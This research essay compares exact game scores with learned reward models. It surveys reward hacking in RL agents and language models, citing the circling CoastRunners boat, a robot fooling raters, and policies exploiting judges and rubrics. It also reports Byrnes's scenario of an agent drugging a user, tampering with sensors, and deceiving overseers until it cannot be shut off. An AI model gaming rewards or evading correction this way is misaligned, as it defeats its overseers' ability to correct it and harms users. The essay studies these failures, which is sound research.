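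They propose grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. An agent teaching a language could learn from its student's exam results, and one searching for stronger materials from measurements of tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report what happened to them, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert's judgment of the recipe on paper would not be grounded.

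This resembles the case for game scores, since a measured outcome is harder to influence than an opinion and can reward strategies nobody had thought of. But Silver and Sutton do not claim that any one measurement is the real objective. They note that earlier successes in games and simulators involved "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", and that the approach did not extend to open-ended, real-world problems. They also accept that an agent pursuing a single signal does not seem like something users could steer towards whatever they want.

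Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network so that it chooses and weighs the measurements better. They describe this as optimization at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals below it. Even if the step count were exact, the reward could be wrong in the ways that learned rewards are, because it would be the output of a learned network.

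Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that future AI systems will learn mainly from experience but thinks that the plan for their rewards would fail. He gives the CoastRunners boat as an example of reward hacking and then looks for similar behaviour in the fitness case. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, a capable agent could take it from the user and attach it to a paint shaker, which would record steps that nobody took. The agent could also drug the user to increase the hours of sleep, or force the user to exercise without end, which would be real exercise but not what the user wanted.

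These are thought experiments, and Byrnes says that they simplify the proposal by leaving out the user's feedback. A user whose tracker is on a paint shaker would presumably complain, and the reward would change. Byrnes agrees that such repairs work today. When programmers see a boat going in circles, they can stop the training, add waypoints to the reward or remove the targets, and try again. He expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once agents can plan well enough to foresee the repair. Such an agent would treat the programmers' intervention as an obstacle and might behave well until they could no longer switch it off. This prediction is about agents far more capable than the boat. For it to come true, an agent with a bad reward must also care about the reward it expects to lose and be able to deceive the people who watch it.

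In a related post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that failures like the boat's will return in future systems because people write reward functions in code rather than natural language. This reason applies more clearly to a step counter than to the network that Silver and Sutton describe, which could take the user's own words into account. But the more the reward depends on how the network interprets the user, the less it resembles a game score. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the human feedback can be regarded as the agent's overall objective, and the reward built from measurements as a means of maximizing it. Both sides therefore expect the measured reward to need correcting, but they disagree about whether people will be able to keep correcting it.

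## The view that every written reward is a stand-in

People can correct a reward only if they have something else to compare it with. On this view, which opposes the previous one, they compare it with what somebody wants, and any reward that a person writes down or a network learns to predict is a proxy for that. A game score and a reward model are both proxies, though one may be better than the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out much of this view six months before Clark and Amodei published their post about the boat.

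"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes formal rewards as "an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent", which an agent can satisfy literally without doing what the designer meant. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the robot's reward depends on how few messes it sees, it can do well by closing its eyes. A designer might notice that good cleaning usually goes with heavy use of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, but the robot could then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. The paper's list of causes of such failures covers both handwritten and learned rewards, and it already includes the misleadingly high predictions that Clark and Amodei later warned about.

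Amodei and colleagues extend the point to the score of a board game because of how the score is computed, not because of the game's rules. The score is an abstract idea, but some sensor or circuit has to compute it, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with that device. So the number an agent receives stands in for the score, regardless of what the score itself stands in for. The CoastRunners boat did not tamper with the device that computed its score.

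Designers also use a stand-in when what they want takes too long to measure. The designer of the cleaning robot may want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can carry out that inspection for every training example, so the designer settles for checking whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The designer can say what they want and could even measure it, but not often enough to train on.

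*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the general claim that the true reward, meaning the designer's preferences over outcomes, is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy. The paper's mathematics assumes this claim rather than proving it. The assumption is easy to accept for a robot in an office, but harder to accept when researchers only want to compare algorithms by their scores.

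### A written reward as evidence

If a reward is only a stand-in, an agent might do better to treat it as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out how to do this. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Whatever value her reward happens to give lava is no evidence of what she wants, because on the ground she had in mind, a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it.

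The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings she is thinking of. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here ξ is one complete run, and φ(ξ) is a list of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. A reward is a list of weights, one for each feature. The weights Alice wrote are *w̃*, and the weights that would express what she wants are *w\**. *M̃* is the setting she had in mind, and π is how she expects the robot to behave there if it follows *w̃*. The expression in square brackets is the value of a run according to what she wants, and 𝔼 averages it over the runs she expects. β measures her skill. She picks a reward at random if β is 0 and almost always picks one of the best if β is large.

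The robot sees *w̃* and has to work backwards to *w\**. Bayes' rule gives the probability that some candidate *w* is what Alice wants:

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here φ̃ is the average features of the runs that the written reward produces in Alice's setting, and *P(w)* is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. *Z̃(w)* is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Dividing by it keeps a candidate from seeming more likely just because it scores everything highly.

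Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention racing games as a case where earning points may lead to winning in the settings a designer considers but not in others. An invented calculation shows how the formula handles this. Suppose the makers of a boat game could have written one of three rules: points for targets, a bonus for finishing, or points for staying at the start. Suppose also that they were equally likely beforehand to want any of the three corresponding results, and that they pictured a course without a lagoon. On that course, the first two rules both make a player follow the route, which hits the most targets and finishes the race. Let a run be worth 1 if it gives the makers what they want and 0 if it doesn't, and let β be 5.

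Makers who care about targets will then write "points for targets" with probability

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^5 + 1} \approx 0.498$$

Makers who care about finishing are as likely to write the scoring rule as makers who care about targets, since it works equally well for both. Makers who want boats to stay at the start will write it with a probability of only 0.007. Someone who sees the rule would reasonably put a little under 50 percent on the makers caring about targets, the same on finishing, and 0.7 percent on staying at the start. The rule is good evidence that the makers did not want boats to stay put, but it doesn't show whether they cared about targets or finishing.

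In a game that does have a lagoon, the agent could earn 3,600 points by circling or 3,000 by racing, using the invented figures given earlier for the boat. Racing still achieves 83 percent of the best result if the makers care about targets, whereas circling achieves nothing if they care about finishing. An agent that guards against the worse of these two cases will race.

The score may be even weaker evidence than this, because the makers wrote it for human players. The formula depends on how the designer expects the player to respond to the reward, and the makers expected people who had chosen to play a racing game. If those people would race whatever the points were for, every scoring rule would lead to the same behaviour, and we could learn nothing about what the makers wanted from the rule they chose. Real players do respond to points, as the lurkers in Asteroids did, so the score is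 some evidence, but of how the makers wanted to steer people who already had their own goals in playing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. In one test, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings of the terrain during design. On the test maps, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that took the written reward literally was drawn to the lava squares. One that used the inferred probabilities and planned for the worst case visited them less and headed for the target on which both sensors matched. In a harder test, the reward had no term for lava. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. The cautious robot again avoided lava better than the literal one, but both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that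 had learned only the familiar kinds of terrain.

A robot that cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also works only if the right reward is among the candidates it considers. In the boat calculation, the agent raced only because "finish the race" was on the list. People included that candidate because they know what races are, and it could not have been derived from the score.

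Later work also assumes that the designer knows more than she writes. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent pieces of evidence about the true reward. That paper and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) both assume that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly", which means that there is a fixed function in her head to recover.

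### When more reward means less of what is wanted

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimize a stand-in. They call two reward functions hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the first and lower the second. Formally, there must be two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. For the boat, let *J*₁ count points and *J*₂ be 1 for finishing and 0 for not finishing. Going from racing to circling raises the first and lowers the second, so the two rewards are hackable.

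Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but gives the owner one clean room instead of two. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen does no harm because it is worth no more than either of the rooms the reward counts.

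This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores higher under the written reward, with 1 against 0.9. But the owner is better off with the second, which cleans 1.9 rooms on average instead of 1.

The main theorem generalizes this. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains some policy along with every slight change to that policy's action probabilities. Then two rewards can be unhackable only if one gives every policy in the set the same return or both rank those policies in the same order. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies that come close to the highest possible reward, so restricting attention to well-trained agents doesn't avoid the result.

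The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where *F* is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. If these counts are the coordinates of a point, each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. When two rewards have different directions, some small step leads uphill for one and downhill for the other, and an open set has room for every small step.

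In a finite set of policies, there may be no change of policy that raises one reward while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is another reward that is unhackable with respect to the first, is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the first. The house with three rooms was such a case until the robot could act at random.

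For a game, the theorem means that the score either ranks all policies exactly as a person's wishes do or can rise at the expense of those wishes. This holds for both exact and learned rewards. But the theorem takes the reward function representing those wishes as given, so it cannot establish that anyone's wishes differ from the score. If a person wants only points, their reward ranks policies exactly as the score does, so the score cannot rise at the expense of their wishes.

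Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and any hacking that does occur need not be severe. Their definition is symmetric, so a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only problem is an elaborate policy that would please everyone but earn little reward. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. The definition also treats a difference of a thousandth of a point the same as a disaster, and the proof does not address which policies a training algorithm will find. For evidence on what happens in practice, they cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues built those proxies by hand to see whether they would fail, so the figure is weak evidence about rewards that people choose in good faith.

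### A boat race with a hidden measure

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the CoastRunners problem and wrote down both the reward and what they wanted. The agent moves around a track one square at a time for 100 steps per run. It gets 3 points whenever it enters a square marked with an arrow while moving clockwise, and it loses 1 point at every step. The researchers also measure performance as the number of clockwise laps minus anticlockwise laps, but the agent never receives this measure.

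The agent can step onto an arrow square, step back and step on again. Each pair of steps earns 3 points and loses 2, so a whole run earns about 50 points with no progress around the track. A boat that laps the track without a wasted step gets the same reward. The incentive to circle is weaker here than in CoastRunners, where circling the lagoon earned more than any normal run. But a boat that completes many laps and occasionally bumps into a wall still earns less than one that shuffles back and forth perfectly, so the reward and the performance measure are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

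Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. They ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to shuffle instead of racing. The two strategies tie when carried out perfectly, so the algorithms probably learned to shuffle because repeating two moves is easier to learn than steering around a whole track.

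Leike and colleagues consider the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a measure it never sees, since the agent can't know that shuffling isn't an equally good way to earn the reward. They reply that designers often fail to state what they want, and that agents should follow an objective in spirit rather than to the letter. They also point out that a faulty reward doesn't correct itself, because an agent gains nothing by closing a loophole, whereas one that plays Tennis badly can earn more reward by playing better.

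The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a correct reward can be written. Lap counting is a written rule, and using it as the reward would have removed the fault. Leike and colleagues say that in real tasks the corresponding function is implicit in the behaviour the designer wants, and that the designer has no access to it either. That is the claim in dispute, and a gridworld whose designers wrote the function themselves cannot support it.

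### Rewards as drafts

The working habits of people who write rewards are better evidence. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people, mostly doctoral students, write a reward for a small grid game. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

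They tried about four rewards each, and 53 percent submitted one that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy for their reward did worse than the best policy for the real aim in at least one layout of the game. One participant gave 0.3 points a step for being hungry but not thirsty, because this is better than being both. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out. As in the boat's lagoon, a small reward for an intermediate state adds up to more than the goal is worth. Most participants (83 percent) judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

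Whether a reward worked depended on the setting. 83 percent of the submitted rewards were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent were valid when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, because it fits the idea that a written reward is reliable in some settings and misleading in others.

The drafts also became too closely fitted to the learning algorithm used to test them. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where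 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A reward that looks good after much adjustment may therefore work well only for the agent its author was training.

This study covers only one toy game, and it gives evidence both for and against the view. The real aim could be stated simply and exactly as 1 point for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and the available algorithms could learn from that reward. Even so, 97 percent of the participants wrote something more elaborate. Practitioners do treat rewards as drafts, but here they were replacing a correct reward with worse ones.

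*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) takes on a task that has no such exact statement. The researchers wanted an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and that sentence was the whole specification. A language model turned it into ten reward programs, and a filter kept five. The researchers trained an agent on each, and a second model, which could also process video, compared the agents in pairs and picked a winner. One of the researchers wrote comments on the winner's driving, and the language model used them to write ten new rewards. The researchers ran four such rounds.

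The researchers repeated the search ten times. All ten final agents met the standards for clean driving, and three placed better on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward experts had refined over a long period. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the researcher, only three of ten agents drove cleanly enough. The search therefore still relied on a person who could recognize good racing without having written a formula for it.

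Ma and colleagues still needed numbers to score the results, and they also revised these measures after seeing what agents did. They first used the time an agent spent touching other cars as a proxy for sportsmanship. Some agents then took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers added time spent off the course. They set the limits by training GT Sophy five times and taking its worst figures, and they counted any agent that exceeded them as last.

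Rewarding the boat for its finishing order instead of its score might not have fixed CoastRunners. In Gran Turismo, an agent that pursued only finishing order could ram its rivals and cut corners. Ma and colleagues also asked for agents that race in reverse or drift as much as possible, and judged the results successful. Finishing order would be no use for measuring success at those tasks.

Their experience also casts doubt on the assumption that a designer has a fixed true reward in mind. They note that a user's description of a task is often vague, and that users refine their idea of the best agent by watching what agents do. If so, the first draft of a reward may not stand in for a finished wish, and the designer works out some of what she wants while revising it.

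### Better and worse proxies

If a points total, a lap counter, a finishing order and a neural network's prediction are all proxies, calling any of them a proxy seems uninformative. The term is informative when used to compare how well rewards match what the designer wants, which requires specifying both what the designer wants and the range of behaviour being considered.

*Correlated Proxies* offers one such test. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human play. It is hackable if the best policy for it falls short of the base policy:

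$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r̃* is the proxy, *r* is the true reward, and π_ref is the base policy. The test applies equally to handwritten and learned rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is also closer to what people usually worry about, because it excludes harmless differences in how the two rewards rank two mediocre policies.

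The points in CoastRunners probably meet the entry condition, because among people who are racing, those who get further hit more targets. The points fail the test if finishing is what matters, because the boat never finished and ordinary players usually do. The same scoring rule could have passed if the targets had reappeared more slowly. So how good a proxy the scoring rule is depends on the game around it, how thoroughly the agent searches for reward, and how far the agent's situation differs from those the designer had in mind.

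All these comparisons need a standard, and any standard that researchers can compute is another written rule. Researchers can address this by comparing an easily obtained measure with a more careful one, as Amodei and colleagues do when they compare visible dirt with the results of a few hours of inspection. The careful judgement may also be imperfect, but it can still show where the easier measure is wrong.

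On this view, an exact reward isn't automatically better than a learned one. A network trained on people's comparisons of boat races would only estimate their judgements, and it would make mistakes that a points counter doesn't. But it would very likely rate a boat that races above one that circles for points, in which case it would be the better proxy for what OpenAI's researchers wanted.

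## The view that exact rewards and learned reward models differ in kind

A network that estimates people's judgements can be a better proxy than a points counter and still fail in a way that the counter cannot. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, distinguished sharply between the two kinds of reward in an August 2024 post. He was criticizing RLHF, which was then the usual last stage in training a chatbot.

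Karpathy contrasted RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo played against itself and was rewarded for winning. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes his thought experiment of training it by RLHF instead. People would compare board positions and pick the ones they preferred, about 100,000 times. A reward model would learn to predict their choices, and the program would then learn to reach positions that look good. Karpathy expected this to go badly, because a position in Go can look good even when the game is lost.

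He thought that chatbots get this kind of training. In the excerpt that Willison (2024) published, he called the reward model "just a vibe check". It gives high scores to the kinds of answers raters seem to like, which is a proxy for solving the user's problem. He added that developers can't run RLHF for very long, because the policy soon learns to game the reward model. But he had no ready substitute, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting some Java code in Python.

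The AlphaGo example combines two properties that can come apart. A win at Go is exact, since a program can work out who won, and it is also what DeepMind's researchers wanted. The CoastRunners score was exact too, but OpenAI's researchers wanted something else. So the example makes a good case for a reward that is both exact and right, and a weaker one for exactness alone. (A later section asks whether winning a board game really escapes the problem.)

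Karpathy has since become more sceptical of rewards in general. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he later called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and thought them badly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. By then, developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, mostly on tasks with a clear right answer. He still considered reinforcement learning better than training models to imitate human answers, and he expected its use to grow. He also saw promise in interactive environments, where a model acts and sees what follows. His later position is closer to the view that every reward is a stand-in, but the difference he had pointed out between counting a result and predicting an opinion remains.

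### Two gaps instead of one

The gap between what people want and the number an agent receives has two parts. For some piece of behaviour, let *W* be its value according to what people want, *S* its value according to the standard they have stated, and *M* the reward the agent gets for it, all on the same scale. Then

$$W - M = (W - S) + (S - M)$$

The first bracket is the specification error, and the second is the estimation error. A reward model can have both, but when a game's own software supplies the score, *M* equals *S*, so only the specification error is left. The score reader that OpenAI probably used for CoastRunners could have added a little estimation error.

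With a reward model, the standard is whatever the raters choose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same division, separating the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between those labels and what people intend. It illustrates the second with a robot from an earlier OpenAI experiment.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes that robot. It was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts on video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model may well have predicted the raters' choices correctly. The error was in the specification, because the raters couldn't judge depth and their choices were therefore a bad guide to what the researchers wanted. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick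 white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

In estimation error, by contrast, the raters' standard is sound and the reward model's prediction is wrong. For example, a reward model might give a high score to a page of chatbot nonsense that no rater would prefer to a sensible answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, in which a small language model was trained on mathematics problems with a larger one judging its answers. Although the judge had the correct answers, in one run the small model learned to exploit it, and what the paper calls the true reward, presumably the correctness of the answers, collapsed. The paper explains that a confused judge may, for example, give a high reward to a wrong answer with a particular format.

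This division needs a standard that somebody accepts for reasons other than that a network produced it, so calling something the standard is not enough. If developers declared the reward model's output to be the standard, its estimation error would be zero by definition, and the page of nonsense would be an excellent answer. That reasoning is valid, but nobody would defend the result. People do defend game scores as standards, as the Asteroids players who waited for saucers would have done.

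Even with two sources of error, a learned reward did better than an exact one in another OpenAI experiment. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. For the exact reward, they spent two hours writing a formula that rewards a backflip. The robot trained on the formula also flipped, but the researchers found its flips much less elegant. The comparison rests only on their own judgement of a single trick.

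### Reward models on Atari

Atari games are convenient for studying estimation error because researchers can compare a reward model's predictions with an actual score. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. The raters were contractors who played the game for five minutes, then followed a short instruction. For Enduro, the instruction was to pass as many cars as possible and not let other cars pass. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that a network could not read it. For comparison, they trained some agents directly on the score and others on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip that had earned more reward in the game.

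With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents came close to those trained on the score in Beamrider and Pong. They also came close in Seaquest and Q\*bert, but more slowly, and they never matched the score-trained agents in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human comparisons usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly less well. In Q\*bert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each game had only one run with human feedback, so small differences mean little.

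In Enduro, training on human feedback led to a higher score than training on the score itself. The algorithm had trouble learning from the score because an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, so the learned reward worked as a shaping reward, giving the agent something to learn from early on.

This result is weak evidence against the score as a standard, and a different algorithm reversed it. Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert game tester, and their agents used an extension of DQN. They tested six of the same games plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games where agents can hardly make progress without demonstrations. Most of their comparisons were synthetic, up to 6,800 per game, and each run lasted 50 million steps. The table compares agents that learned from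 a reward model with agents that used the same demonstrations and received the actual score.

| Game | Trained on the reward model | Trained on the game score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
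| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The score was the better reward in seven of the nine games, including Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is unequal, because their feedback covered less than 1 percent of what the agent experienced. Their method still beat pure imitation of the tester in seven games and surpassed the tester in two, Pong and Enduro. The tester set a low standard at Pong, having lost by eight points on average.

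Some of the shortfall comes from the form of the feedback. If one clip is worth 10 points, a rater who prefers the other gives the same label whether it is worth 11 or 100, so the model has trouble learning how much better one event is than another. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model did not capture how much more the player earns by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, partly for this reason and partly because the researchers had changed how games end.

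The clearest evidence of estimation error comes from frozen reward models. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No agent did significantly better this way, although a fully trained reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. As training went on, their predicted reward rose steeply while their game score fell, because they had found behaviour to which the frozen model assigned high reward but which did not score well in the game. If the labels used to train these models came from the game score, as in most of the study's runs, the raters' judgement played no part and the whole discrepancy was estimation error.

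Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they repeated the same volley more or less forever. The reward model had learned only part of the score from the early clips, so agents that maximized this part gained no reward by finishing a point.

Human raters added a different kind of discrepancy. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, and the agent became passive. Between 5 and 10 percent of the human labels were also plain mistakes.

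All these experiments judge agents by their game scores and reward models by how closely they agree with those scores. If Christiano and colleagues had included CoastRunners, and their raters had preferred racing to circling, the agent would have finished its races but scored less than the boat that circled in the lagoon, and the result would have been counted as a failure of human feedback. The Atari studies are therefore good evidence of how well a network can learn a known standard, but they can't show that the standard was the right one.

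### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Language models have no game score, so Gao and colleagues created a substitute. They treated the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the "gold" reward, and used that model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimized a policy against each small model and measured how the gold reward changed. The policies were versions of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

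They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers to a question and the small reward model picks the one it rates highest. To measure how far the optimization had moved the answers from those of the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. For best-of-*n*, it is

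$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With *d* as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the errors reduce it later. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it still held up to *n* = 60,000.

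Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gold reward is back where it began. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as invented values. The peak is then at *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. At *d* = 4, the small model would be choosing from some 24 million answers, and its favourite would be no better by the gold standard than an answer taken at random. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at

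$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The small model's own score keeps going up all the while, so nobody who watched only that number would know when to stop.

Random noise in the predictions can't explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the gold reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with a predicted score of *x̂* then has an expected gold reward of

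$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{x}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, each extra point of predicted reward brings half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward still rises. It can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will learn to ramble.

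Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, and found that leaving out the separate reward model doesn't help. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that earlier work often took the reward model as given, without examining how much comparison data a policy needs to move a certain distance.

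The gold reward is also a learned model. In the equation above, Gao and colleagues measured *S* − *M* and had no access to *W*, which they acknowledge as the main limitation of their work. A poor answer that the 6-billion-parameter model scored highly would have counted as a success. Their curves show what happens when one network imitates another, and we can plausibly assume, but they don't show, that a network imitating people fails in the same way.

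### Rubrics: a written standard with a learned judge

Recent work on language models often replaces the single overall rating with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns. The standard is written down, as in a game, but a neural network applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this setup to measure errors in the rubric separately from errors in applying it.

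The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The verifier was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three more capable models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but only for evaluation. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. Many of the errors were simple. For example, when a criterion asked for two things, the verifier often accepted an answer with only one.

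A better verifier did not make the answers good, however. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to correctness or to leaving things out. The model could therefore score well by adding facts, as the CoastRunners boat did by hitting targets.

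Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel as a stronger reference and "not ground truth". Its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they may share blind spots with the verifiers. The judges who worked without a rubric were models too, so the evidence that the answers got worse depends on those models' preferences. Each set-up had only one training run. With those reservations, the study supports the distinction between the two errors, since the researchers could reduce the estimation error considerably and still have a rubric that rewarded the wrong thing.

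### What the difference changes in practice

An exact scoring rule applies the same way in every state. When the boat entered the lagoon, the game kept awarding points for targets by the same rule as on the track, even though those points no longer had much to do with racing. Someone who knows the rule can work out in advance how many points an unfamiliar situation will give. A reward model has no such rule. In a state unlike any its raters saw, its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, so the practical way to find out the reward is to run the model on that state.

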